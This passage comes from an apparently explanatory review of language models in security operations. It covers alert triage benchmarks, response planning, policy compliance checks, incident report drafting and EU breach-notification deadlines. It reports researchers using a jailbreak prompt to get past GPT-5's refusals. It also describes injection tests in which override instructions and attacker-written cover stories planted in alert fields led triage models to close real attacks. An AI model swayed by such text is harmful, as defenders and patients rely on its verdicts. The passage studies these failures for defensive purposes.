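|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 50 | 4 | 30 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 | 46 | 4 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 | 42 | 4 | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 32 | 4 | 14 |

GPT-5's accuracy was 98% on the even set and 97% on the uneven one. On the uneven set, all four models found four of the five attacks, yet their accuracy ranged from 51% to 97%, entirely because of how they handled false alarms. Five attacks are too few to measure a detection rate, since finding four is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to over 99%.

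The task was easier than real triage because each alert came with the recording that contained the answer. The dataset behind the even set also stores harmless and malicious traffic in separate recordings, so a model could often judge the whole file rather than the individual connection. GPT-5 refused some of the benchmark's tasks on policy grounds, so the researchers used a jailbreak prompt to bypass the refusals and complete the tasks.

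SIABench also has 25 longer investigations with 229 questions in total, adapted from platforms that train junior analysts. They cover memory dumps, malware, network traffic and phishing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions in each investigation but fully solved only 8 of the 25. GPT-5 averaged 81% and fully solved 5. Later questions often depend on earlier ones, so a model that fails to extract a malicious PDF from network traffic, for example, cannot analyse it.

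Llama-3.1-8B, the general model on which several of the specialised ones are based, averaged 7% and solved none of the investigations. It used up all its turns on 63% of the questions, often by repeating the same command. Jajodia and colleagues did not test the specialised versions. Security training would have to change how the model uses tools, as well as what it knows, to make it useful for investigations.

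### ALERT-BENCH: the model has to find the evidence

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had the model start with one alert and decide what evidence to look up. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded company activity, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM. The test used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

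The researchers compared five ways of organising an investigation, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from 2025:

- a direct prompt, with up to three searches and a single pass;
- ReAct, in which each search result guides the next search;
- Self-Consistency, which takes the majority verdict of three ReAct investigations;
- Self-Refine, in which the model reviews and revises its own verdict;
- Chain-of-Verification, in which it writes and answers checking questions before revising.

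The direct prompt did best, with an F1 of 0.744, but it closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification did worst, closing 70.2% of the attack alerts and using more than six times as many tokens as the direct prompt.

Many of the mistakes followed searches that found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Some attacks may leave fewer traces and be harder to judge. But an empty result can also mean the model searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour, and none of the five methods checked for this before closing the alert.

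Self-review usually made verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts and overturned 79 correct ones, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and overturned 132. In most of Self-Refine's reversals, the model had found no new records and was reinterpreting the ones it already had. The model also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, and with four of the five methods it retrieved fewer records before closing.

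Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA around these failures. It divides the work between four components:

1. The Strategist, a language model, decides what to search for and proposes a verdict with supporting evidence.
2. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches and records whether each one succeeded, failed or found nothing.
3. The Adversary, a language model that cannot see the Strategist's private reasoning, challenges the proposed verdict.
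4. The Judge, also a language model, decides or asks for another round. It may close an alert only if there is evidence of a harmless explanation or the search has been thorough enough.

AIDA with GPT-4.1 missed 7 of 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with roughly 2 cents for the cheapest earlier method.

The debate between the components cannot explain the drop in missed attacks, because the Judge never caught an attack that the Strategist had missed. It overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a false alarm that the Strategist would have escalated. In a separate test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone found 92.6% of the attacks, the same as the full system. The improvement must therefore come from the first stage, perhaps from its instructions to treat an empty search as a gap in the evidence. The researchers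 had also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have helped.

Another weakness of the sample is that two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no false alarms. Escalating every alert from these two rules would have found more attacks than AIDA did, without a language model. A SOC would not know this in advance, and on a busy public website the same errors would often be harmless. Still, AIDA's result mostly reflects how well it recognises one noisy kind of scanning. AIDA missed all three alerts about service scanning and one of the two about an attacker gaining administrator rights.

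Given the same instructions, AIDA found 19 of the 20 attack alerts in a second recording with more varied attacks. This is somewhat reassuring, but both recordings come from the same dataset family, so neither shows how well the system would work on another organisation's logs.

### Counting lost attacks in a simulated company

ALERT-BENCH scores each alert separately, but an attack often raises several. A SOC can close one of them and still catch the attacker through another. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) therefore counted an attack as missed only if all its alerts were closed.

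Canale simulated a company with 200 people, 343 devices and about 415,000 log events a day, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. The simulation includes 26 types of attack, from stolen login sessions to insiders copying data, as well as harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups.

Detection rules first turn suspicious events into signals, each with a weight w between 0 and 1. Rules that fire often get less weight. A program then combines the signals about each person, machine or service into a risk score r:

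r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals, each with a weight of 0.5, raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. This passes the threshold of 0.7, so the program raises an alert. The language model receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and information about the people and machines involved. If the model classifies the alert as benign with a confidence of at least 0.7, the alert closes.

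In a two-day run, the detection stage found 39 of the 73 attacks. The table shows what happened to those 39 when a model sorted the alerts.

| Set-up | False alarms per day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 (31%) |
| Gemini 4 as an agent with search tools | 9.3 | 9 (23%) |

Both Gemini models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed between a third and nearly half of the detected attacks. Using the search tools kept three more attacks but let through almost three times as many false alarms. With only 39 attacks, the differences between set-ups are uncertain, but every set-up removed a large share of the attacks.

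The errors came from classifying real events as harmless, not from inventing evidence. No answer cited an event that was missing from the input. Repeating the question would not have helped with Flash-Lite, which gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts when Canale reran them at a temperature of zero.

### Misleading text in alerts

Attackers write some of the text in an alert, such as the name of a file or the command that starts it. Canale first added crude instructions to these fields, such as an order to ignore previous ones. They had almost no effect. Flash-Lite closed one extra attack, and Gemini 4 closed no extra ones.

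Plausible cover stories worked better, such as a claim that the operations team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent fix. In this test, another language model played the attacker, writing text for the fields and trying again after seeing the verdict. Flash-Lite had already closed 19 of 46 attacks without any added text. The cover stories got it to close 22% of the other 27 at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. For Gemini 4, the figure was 17% after one attempt and did not rise in three more.

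A real attacker would rarely see the verdict after each attempt, so the 56% is close to a worst case. The first-attempt figures don't depend on that feedback, and they are high enough to matter. Canale's prompt told the model to treat every field as untrusted data, but this instruction offers little protection against a false statement that looks like ordinary data.

### When reinforcement learning closed more attacks

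Canale also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,208 simulated alerts, first with supervised training and then with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used for Minerva. When the test contained only attack types from the training data, the small model wrongly closed 26.9% of attack alerts after supervised training and 15.6% after GRPO. Flash-Lite wrongly closed 45.2%.

The result reversed when Canale left ten attack types out of the training and tested the model on them. The supervised model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts for these unfamiliar attacks. After GRPO, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them across six training runs, and the share of familiar attacks it closed rose from 11% to between 14% and 34%. A second pass of supervised training instead lowered the share to 13% for unfamiliar attacks and 2% for familiar ones, without letting through more false alarms.

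The reward may explain part of this. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point and closing an attack lost 1 point. Sending an attack to an analyst earned 0.5 points, and sending a false alarm earned nothing. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and sending it to an analyst earns 0.5p. Closing therefore earns more whenever p is below 0.4. A model trained on this reward should learn to close an alert that has a one-in-three chance of being an attack, which few SOC managers would accept.

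Making the penalty for closing an alert about a real attack five times larger gave mixed results. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers, which can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. Rewards also differed within only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups, so the model had little to learn from. The experiment shows problems with one reward and a small amount of training data, but it does not establish that reinforcement learning is unsuitable for triage.

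### Fixed rules that limit what the model may close

In the simplest version of this safeguard, the model could close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. This caught 6 of the 17 attacks that Flash-Lite had missed, but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

Canale then built a complete system with several changes. Rare and severe signals went straight to analysts, as did any alert with a risk of at least 0.9. The detection stage used rules tuned to the simulated company and passed some of each person's or machine's risk to connected people and machines. In three new two-day simulations, this stage found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 would reach an analyst whatever the model answered, so the model could miss at most 25. Gemini 4 missed none of those 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

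Without the fixed confidence and risk limits, the system would have lost four more attacks, but the better detection stage made a larger difference. In one simulation, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks with the original detection stage and 67% with the new one, at the same number of false alarms. Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

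The perfect score did not hold in three further simulations, where Gemini 4 missed four of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict. The detection rules were also much weaker on unfamiliar attacks, and a triage model cannot recover an attack that never raises an alert. The whole system found 88% of the attack types for which Canale had tuned the rules and 17% of the others.

The small Qwen models always reported a confidence of 0.9, because every example in their supervised training had that value, so the confidence limit never stopped them. In the complete system, the version with one pass of supervised training missed 15 of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on the model. The version with GRPO missed four, and the version with two supervised passes missed none.

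The study has one author and uses simulated data. The simulated company suffers about 49 attacks a day, far more than any real organisation of 200 people, and its logs are nearly complete. When Canale ran the detection stage on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, it found the attackers only once within a limit of 100 false alarms a day. The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to a real SOC, but a team could use the same method to measure results on its own past incidents before letting a model close anything.

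### CrowdStrike's triage model

Unlike Canale, Khanna and colleagues at CrowdStrike had hundreds of thousands of real Windows alerts that analysts had already labelled. They trained Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, an open model from NVIDIA, on 388,336 alerts from eight weeks. They used alerts from the next two weeks for adjustments and the 42,686 alerts from the week after that for the final test.

The first stage searched automatically for a good prompt. The best one reached 87.5% accuracy on the adjustment data, but it consisted largely of rigid thresholds, such as calling an alert benign if the activity was common enough. The developers rejected it because such rules are brittle and explain little to an analyst. They chose a prompt that scored 72.0% but encouraged broader reasoning, then trained the model with supervised learning on its own correct answers and with GRPO. Training raised accuracy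 on the same data to 87.7%, about the same as the rejected prompt, with reasoning that analysts could read. Accuracy in the final test was 82.6%.

Writing out the reasoning made the model's confidence scores unreliable. Once the written reasoning concludes that an alert is malicious, the model is almost certain to output "malicious", whether or not the reasoning is right. The developers therefore trained a second model to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and to estimate the probability that the verdict was correct. A model without this training was useless for the task because it gave almost the same score to every verdict.

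CrowdStrike's analysts were willing to close alerts automatically if 98% of the closed alerts were harmless. The developers set the confidence threshold to meet this target on the adjustment data. In the final test, the system closed 64.8% of the harmless alerts, but only 90.8% of the alerts it closed were harmless. The paper attributes the drop to differences between the two sets of alerts, which were only weeks apart.

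This also weakens the paper's main comparison. A version trained to give a verdict without reasoning closed only 21.8% of the harmless alerts, but 98.3% of its closures were correct. At a lower threshold, it closed 75.6%, and 89.2% of its closures were correct. The reasoning model's advantage is therefore much smaller than the reported 43 points, and it may disappear when both systems make a similar share of mistakes.

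The published figures for a sample of 1,000 test alerts imply that about 60% were malicious. If that sample is typical, the system closed roughly 4% of all malicious alerts. In a SOC where attacks are much rarer, a smaller share of the closed alerts would be attacks, but the system could still close about 4% of the malicious alerts.

CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, the company's public account of the research, claims that the system lets teams safely close more harmless alerts. It reports the 64.8% alongside the 98% target but omits the drop to 90.8%. It also claims that specialisation beats scale, because the best general model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.6, was right only 66.6% of the time. Claude classified 53% of the malicious alerts as benign, but it had not been trained on how CrowdStrike's analysts label alerts, so the comparison measures the value of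 that training as well as of the specialised model.

CrowdStrike has also used LoRA to train a larger Nemotron model to translate plain-language questions into its log query language. Citing internal tests with NVIDIA, CrowdStrike claims that a smaller fine-tuned model writes such queries with 96% accuracy, and that its customised models make investigations up to five times faster and triage more than three times as accurate. The triage claim implies that the starting model was right less than a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing if triage here means choosing between closing and escalating an alert.

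### Cisco's summaries for analysts

Cisco gives its fine-tuned model a more limited role. At the Black Hat Europe security conference in London, the company connected Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct to its product for investigating incidents. Analysts could press a button to get a summary of an incident, a digest of the work already done and recommended next steps. The model also wrote a summary before an analyst closed the case.

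Cisco claims the deployment showed that the model was effective under real conditions, but gives no figures for accuracy or time saved. A poor summary could still mislead an analyst, but the risk is lower than with automatic closure because the analyst makes the decision and can open the original records.

### Planning the response and knowing when to stop

Once a SOC has confirmed an attack, it must decide how to respond. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to plan responses, using 68,000 incidents paired with response plans and reasoning. The model tracks six goals: contain the attack, assess its extent, preserve the evidence, remove the attacker, prevent a repeat and restore the service. At the clinics, this might mean disconnecting the portal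 server, searching other machines for the same file, copying the disk, deleting the scheduled task, installing the patch and bringing the portal back.

At each step, retrieval adds current information about any vulnerabilities in the logs. The model proposes three actions and simulates how many more steps would remain after each, and the software picks the one with the shortest predicted recovery. On logs from 25 published incidents, the plans were up to 22% shorter than those of much larger general models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3.

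The same researchers later gave the planner a way to abstain. In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), they compute a consistency score from the predicted recovery times T₁ to T_N of the N proposed actions:

λ = exp( −(β/N) Σᵢ (Tᵢ − T̄)² )

Here T̄ is the average prediction and β, set to 0.9, controls how quickly disagreement lowers the score λ. The planner acts only if λ is above 0.9. Three predictions of six steps give a score of 1, so it proceeds. Predictions of six, six and seven steps give 0.82, so it abstains. When it abstains, it tests the preferred action in a copy of the network or asks an expert, adds the result to the model's input and tries again.

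The researchers chose the threshold using 100 cases in which the planner's preferred action was useless or harmful. The threshold stops at least 95% of such actions, provided that new cases resemble the old ones, which an unfamiliar kind of attack might not. The score also cannot detect a mistake that all three predictions share, and Flash-Lite's identical wrong verdicts suggest that such mistakes may be common.

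In tests on the 25 incidents, plans averaged 12.0 actions, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the general models. Without abstention, the share of useless or harmful actions rose from 2% to 6%. The planner requested feedback an average of 2.2 times per incident, and about half of these requests were unnecessary. The extra requests seem acceptable, since acting without feedback may mean shutting down the wrong server.

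Fine-tuning alone did not produce this result. When Hammar and colleagues removed both the simulated look-ahead and the learning from feedback, the average plan grew to 21 actions, longer than Gemini's. They also wrote the reference plans themselves. They counted actions rather than minutes, and an action such as rebuilding a server can take all day, so a shorter plan would not necessarily reopen the clinics' portal sooner.

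## Writing incident reports and compliance documents

Once the clinics have dealt with the attack, they still have documents to write. An auditor may ask whether their patching policy meets the NIST control on repairing known flaws. Managers want a report on the incident, and the data protection regulator needs a notification. Each task draws on different evidence. A policy assessment depends on what the organisation has written down, while an incident report depends on the logs and the investigators' findings. A legal notification also includes judgments that can't be drawn from logs.

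### How a model checks a policy against a control

Security policies often run to hundreds of pages. Most systems therefore check one control at a time:

1. A program splits the policies into passages of a few hundred tokens. The passages overlap slightly, so that a rule at a boundary is less likely to lose its context.
2. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. The program converts the control in the same way and selects the closest passages.
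3. In some systems, a reranking model then scores each selected passage together with the control and changes the order.
4. The language model receives the control and the best passages, and returns a verdict with reasons.

Matching by meaning helps because a policy may say "software updates" where the NIST control says "flaw remediation".

Suppose the clinics' policy says that IT staff must install critical updates promptly. This passage is relevant, but the control also requires a time limit and the policy gives none, so the right verdict is partial coverage. Even full coverage would only mean that the written policy is complete, since the clinics could have had a seven-day rule and still left the portal unpatched for nine days.

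### ReCon: small models on a desktop computer

Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, tested eight open models of up to 14 billion parameters on a desktop computer without a separate graphics card. They wanted a tool that small organisations could run without sending confidential policies to a provider. Certified auditors supplied three sets of real policy documents and their verdicts on whether each set met the 93 controls in ISO 27002. The auditors had passed 21 controls in one set, 55 in another and all 93 in the third. Each model judged every control in each set with 12 different ways of retrieving passages, which produced 26,784 verdicts.

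The best model, IBM's Granite 4.1 with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the auditors on 80.65% of the verdicts in its best set-up. A program that passed every control would have agreed on 60.6%, which makes Granite's score less impressive. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of good controls that the model passed and the share of bad ones that it failed. Granite scored 75.0% on this measure, while passing everything would score 50%. Four of the eight models scored below 60%, including the largest, Phi-4.

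Granite's mistakes also tended to be of the more dangerous kind. Its balanced accuracy and the two published measures of agreement imply that it passed about four in ten of the controls that the auditors had failed and wrongly failed fewer than one in ten of the others.

Several models confused the ISO requirement with the retrieved policy passages, which were both in the prompt, and some sample answers suggest that this caused some of their errors. Gemma 3n, for example, reported that a policy mentioned data masking when only the ISO text did. A program could catch many of these errors by requiring the model to quote the policy and then searching the policy for the quotation.

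The models' confidence scores did not help find the errors. The models typically reported 30 for a fail and 90 or 95 for a pass, so the score added no information beyond the verdict. Gemma 3 reported 65 both when it was right and when it was wrong.

### Relevant evidence and sufficient evidence

Saha and Shukla (2026), in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, used a longer list of controls and a finer scale. Their system, PACE, assessed 1,007 controls from NIST SP 800-53 against two organisations' sets of policies, each about 80,000 words long. It classified each control as fully, partially or not covered. Shukla also worked on *ReCon*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

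Two security researchers labelled every control separately and then resolved their disagreements. They judged 10.9% of the controls fully covered at one organisation and 12.9% at the other, with more than 40% partially covered at both. Their initial agreement was 0.76 and 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were between full and partial coverage, so some of the model's errors are probably on controls that experts also disagree about.

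PACE first asks the model to judge the policy's coverage. If coverage is partial or absent, it then asks what is missing and how to improve the policy. The table compares F1 scores, in per cent, for PACE and other methods using the same general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Method | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval step | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| Retrieve whole documents | 51.8 | 51.1 |
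| Retrieve passages by shared words | 56.0 | 54.3 |
| Retrieve by meaning, answer everything in one step | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| Retrieve by meaning and rerank, then assess in one step | 74.2 | 69.8 |
| PACE: retrieve by meaning, give the verdict first | 88.5 | 82.3 |

Retrieving short passages by meaning clearly helped. Separating the verdict from the advice seems to have helped even more, although one of the single-step methods follows an earlier system and may also differ from PACE in its prompts. The choice of model also mattered a lot. With Llama 3.1-8B, PACE judged 41.3% of the controls at organisation A correctly, less than the 47.3% it would have scored by answering "not covered" every time.

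An auditor also needs to know whether the policy text supports the verdict. Reviewers examined the retrieved passages for 200 controls at each organisation. The top passage was relevant for 71.5% of the controls at A and 68.5% at B. It was enough on its own to support the assessment for 69.0% at A and 65.5% at B, so an auditor who read only that passage could not have confirmed the verdict for about a third of the controls.

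Saha and Shukla report higher precision for the top three passages (83.5% and 80.0%) than for the first alone. By their formula, this would mean that the second and third passages were relevant more often than the first, which is unlikely. The figures are more likely the share of controls with at least one relevant passage among the three.

Neither study counted how many final verdicts rested on adequate evidence. The closest measure comes from PACE, where reviewers rated how well the explanations were grounded in the policy text. The ratings averaged 4.4 and 4.2 out of 5, which is encouraging, but some verdicts could still be baseless. Verdicts of "not covered" are especially hard to check because no passage can prove that a rule is missing from the other 350 pages. The program may have looked in the wrong place, as can also happen when a log search during triage finds nothing.

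PACE's account of what was missing also scored well, at 4.3 and 4.1. Its recommendations scored only 3.7 and 3.5, probably because a good recommendation depends on facts that are not in the policies, such as who has the authority to take a server offline. A full assessment took about four hours and cost $84.60, so an organisation could afford to repeat it after every major policy change if somebody has time to review the results.

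### Finding policy gaps after an attack

An incident can reveal that a policy was too weak even if it met the standard on paper. *Automated Post-Incident Policy Gap Analysis via Threat-Informed Evidence Mapping* (Oh, Yong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses GPT-4o to connect an attack to the rules that should have stopped it. Its input was Windows logs from one simulated attack, in which repeated failed logins preceded a successful one. The system identified this as password guessing, ATT&CK technique T1110. It then retrieved the relevant rules from the organisation's policy and compared them with those in a baseline of good practice.

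It found that the policy allowed too many failed logins before locking an account and did not require password changes often enough. Each finding came with the log events and policy text behind it, so a reviewer could check it. The finding about failed logins follows directly from the attack. The finding about password changes is more doubtful and may have been poor advice despite its traceable source, since NIST's password guidelines have advised against routine changes since 2017.

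Oh and colleagues' experiment shows that the steps can work together on a simple attack. They did not measure time saved or accuracy, so the experiment does not show how often the system would find the right gaps.

### Drafting an incident report

Analysts spend a lot of time on reports. One practitioner interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said that filling in templates and summarising alerts was a significant part of the job, and some teams had already tried using models to write reports.

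Fully automatic incident summaries often left out key details and introduced factual errors, according to *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), as cited in *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026). Summaries written with human involvement were more reliable.

Phan and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by limiting what the model could write about. Their system starts with the output of automated defence software: the probable stage of the attack, the times of key events, the links between programs and machines, and the reason for the defensive action. It converts these into labelled text fields and tells the model, LLaMA-2-13B, to make no claims beyond them. A program then splits the draft into individual claims and computes

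F = (claims that match the evidence) / (all claims)

If F is below 0.8, the model has to write the report again.

With an ordinary prompt, 32% of the model's claims had no support in the evidence. The full system reduced this to 8%. Without the final check it was 14%, so most of the improvement came from the structured input and the prompt. Filling in a fixed template, with no free writing, led to a slightly lower rate of invented events than the full system (5.2% versus 6.1%), but the rate of omitting important evidence was 22.5%.

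The evaluation counted 28% of the template's claims as unsupported, even though the template copies its contents from the evidence. The matching program may have rejected true claims because of their wording. The system also uses this program to decide whether to rewrite a report, which favours the system in the comparison.

Even an 8% rate is high for a document that somebody has to sign. If errors were independent, a report with ten claims would have no unsupported ones only 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰). The 0.8 threshold would accept a report in which one claim in five had no support. F also doesn't penalise omissions, so a report with only one supported sentence would get a perfect score. And "supported" only means that a claim agrees with the defence software. In Phan and colleagues' worked example, the software gave its chosen attack stage a probability of 0.78. If that stage was wrong,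 a perfectly faithful report would repeat the mistake.

Similar problems occur in reports on penetration tests, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. *Beyond Automation* (2026) found that reports written with a model's help could exaggerate what an attack had achieved or assign a result to the wrong machine. One tester could not reproduce a reported attack, and the model corrected its demonstration and the report only after the tester pointed this out. Two other testers asked the model to check for missing results, and it found several in its own notes. Asking for such a check takes little effort, but testers cannot count on it to find everything.

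### Using a model to review reports

Senior analysts often review reports before they go out. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) tested whether a model could do some of this reviewing. They began with 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners, mostly SOC analysts and managers. The practitioners wanted a clear conclusion, next steps in order of priority, the effect on the business and a traceable path from evidence to conclusion. One complained that reports often just listed IP addresses, leaving the recipient to find out what the machines were for.

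Okada and colleagues turned these criteria into a checklist and built a system called MESSALA to apply it. For each item, one call to the model gives a quick judgment, and another breaks the item into questions specific to the report. For example, if the report attributes odd traffic to maintenance work, the model checks whether the report identifies the work and whether the times of the work and the traffic match. The model then uses both results to give a score from 1 to 5.

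Five practitioners scored 40 real reports and 10 synthetic ones, giving 755 item scores for comparison. The table shows the rank correlation between the model's scores and the practitioners' average, and the typical error in points (root mean square error). The simple prompt used the same checklist without the extra steps.

| Model | Correlation, simple prompt | Correlation, MESSALA | Error, simple prompt | Error, MESSALA |
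|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.52 | 1.06 |

The extra steps mainly made GPT-4.1's scores less generous and hardly changed its ranking of good and bad items. An error of almost a point on a five-point scale is still large enough to get an acceptable section rated as good. Okada and colleagues did not publish how closely the practitioners agreed with each other on these scores, so it is hard to know how much better a second human reviewer would do. In an earlier trial of the checklist, two experienced reviewers agreed on whether a report satisfied an item for just over 60% of the items.

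The researchers also made 44 test cases by planting defects in good reports, such as removing the reasons for a conclusion. MESSALA clearly identified the defect in 29, partly identified it in 9 and missed it in 6. The simple prompt clearly identified it in 16, partly identified it in 15 and missed it in 13. MESSALA costs about four cents and takes just over three minutes per report, so it could be a useful check before a senior analyst reads the draft.

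However, the planted defects were mostly missing reasons, context or actions rather than false facts. MESSALA receives the report without the logs, so it cannot check whether a clear and detailed statement is true. All 40 real reports also concluded that the alert was harmless, so the test provides little evidence about reports on actual breaches, where a false statement can do the most damage.

### The legal deadlines

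Three EU laws could apply to the attack on the clinics. NIS2 covers organisations in important sectors, including health care, and its main reporting duty is for significant incidents. The GDPR covers breaches of personal data. The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of products with digital elements, so it would apply to the portal's vendor, not the clinics.

| Law and event | Early warning | Fuller notification | Final report |
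|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2: significant incident | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the fuller notification |
| GDPR: personal data breach | None | 72 hours, where feasible | No fixed date; missing details can follow in stages |
| Cyber Resilience Act: severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the fuller notification |
| Cyber Resilience Act: vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |

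The 24-hour and 72-hour limits start when the organisation becomes aware of the event. If the clinics became aware at 6 a.m. on Monday, their NIS2 early warning would be due by 6 a.m. on Tuesday and both 72-hour notifications by 6 a.m. on Thursday.

The amount of detail grows at each stage. According to the text of NIS2 reproduced by Springlex (2022), the early warning indicates, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Luxembourg's regulator, ILR, notes that an organisation can send this warning before it knows the impact. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity and impact, along with any available technical traces of the attack. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report at that point and the final report within a month of handling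 the incident, according to *Chapter IV*, law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the rules.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties are the newest. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they start on 11 September 2026, and manufacturers report through a single platform to both the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

NIS2 is a directive, so each country has its own version. Galvão, Coelho and Campos (2026) point out in *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* that national law sets the specific duties. Amendments can also change the deadlines, so a drafting assistant should retrieve the current official text for the right country.

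### Filling in the Italian notification form

Arrus, Di Gisi and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Incident Response*, built a system that begins with a suspicious program and ends with a draft for Italy's data protection authority. It handles malware for Linux devices with ARM processors, such as cameras and routers:

1. A conventional classifier examines the program's structure and predicts whether it steals data. On test samples, it was right 96.7% of the time.
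2. If the prediction is yes, the system runs the program in an isolated environment that records its actions and simulates the internet.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the activity logs and fills in fields that match three sections of the official form.
4. The model then receives the recorded network traffic and adds further details.
5. Ordinary software turns the result into a PDF for a person to check and submit.

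Arrus and colleagues demonstrated the system on a single malware sample. They published part of the completed form but did not measure how many fields were correct. The 96.7% applies only to the classifier, which uses no language model. Their claim that the system significantly reduces the time needed is plausible, but they did not measure the time saved.

A more basic problem is that the evidence comes from an isolated test, which involves no real patients and has no record of what left the organisation. In the demonstration, the program renamed itself, looked up internet addresses and tried to connect to more than 100 other machines. These actions help describe the attack, but they cannot establish whose data the attackers took.

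Arrus and colleagues argue that the fixed fields reduce the risk of invented content. But as with STIX files, the contents can be false even when the format is valid. A required field may even lead the model to guess, so the form should allow "not yet known" as an answer wherever the law does.

### Which fields the clinics' logs can support

The table divides the main contents of the clinics' GDPR notification into what a model could draft from records and what a person has to decide.

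| Field | What the records can support | What needs a human or legal judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the attack | The time when the web server started the command shell | Whether the attackers were already inside before then |
| When the clinics became aware | The times of the alert, the escalation and the discovery that files had left | Which of these started the 72-hour limit |
| Method of entry | Web server logs and the missing patch | Whether the evidence is strong enough to name the cause |
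| Data taken | File names, sizes and destination, if the server logged them | What the documents contain and which legal category they belong to |
| Number of people | A count of patient accounts linked to the files | Duplicates, relatives named in the documents and a fair estimate |
| Likely consequences | Very little | The risk of extortion, fraud or embarrassment for patients |
| Measures taken | Records showing when staff disconnected the server and installed the patch | Whether the measures are adequate, and what the clinics will promise to do next |
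| Informing patients | Contact details and a record of messages sent | Whether the risk is high enough that the law requires it |

Suppose the logs show that 3,400 files left the network, and the model writes, "The attackers obtained the encrypted records of 3,400 patients." The number of patients may differ from the number of files, since one patient may have uploaded ten files and a single file may name a whole family. The word "encrypted" has no source, and the model may have added it because notifications often mention encryption. A reviewer who checks only the number will find it in the logs and may approve the sentence.

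### Why an unsupported statement is a legal risk

The regulator may use the clinics' notification to decide whether patients need a warning. If the clinics wrongly say that the files were encrypted, the regulator may see less need for one, and patients may not watch for fraud. Breaking the GDPR's notification rules can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

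Even a true statement can cause trouble if the organisation has no evidence for it, because the GDPR's accountability principle requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they complied. If the regulator asks how the clinics knew that the files were encrypted, they can't cite the model's text as evidence. They would have to find evidence afterwards or withdraw the statement, and withdrawing it would make the rest of the notification less credible.

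Statements that investigators found no evidence of something need particular care. "We found no evidence that the attackers opened the files" is reassuring if the server records every file access, but if it keeps no such records, the sentence is true and still badly misleading. The model can distinguish these cases only if someone has told it what the server logs.

Errors can also make the clinics look worse than they were. A model given information about the nine-day delay might write that the clinics "failed to meet their legal duty to patch". But whether the delay broke a legal duty depends on the law, the risk and what else the clinics had done to protect the portal. Patients who sue could quote the sentence as an admission.

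Fluent writing makes these errors harder to notice because a false sentence looks like the standard wording around it. A safer system would attach a log entry, a case note or a named person's decision to every factual statement, and leave a field blank when it had no such source. The staged deadlines make this practical, since the first notification doesn't have to be complete. A compliance officer would still have to check that each source supports the statement it's attached to.

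### How much evidence there is for fine-tuning

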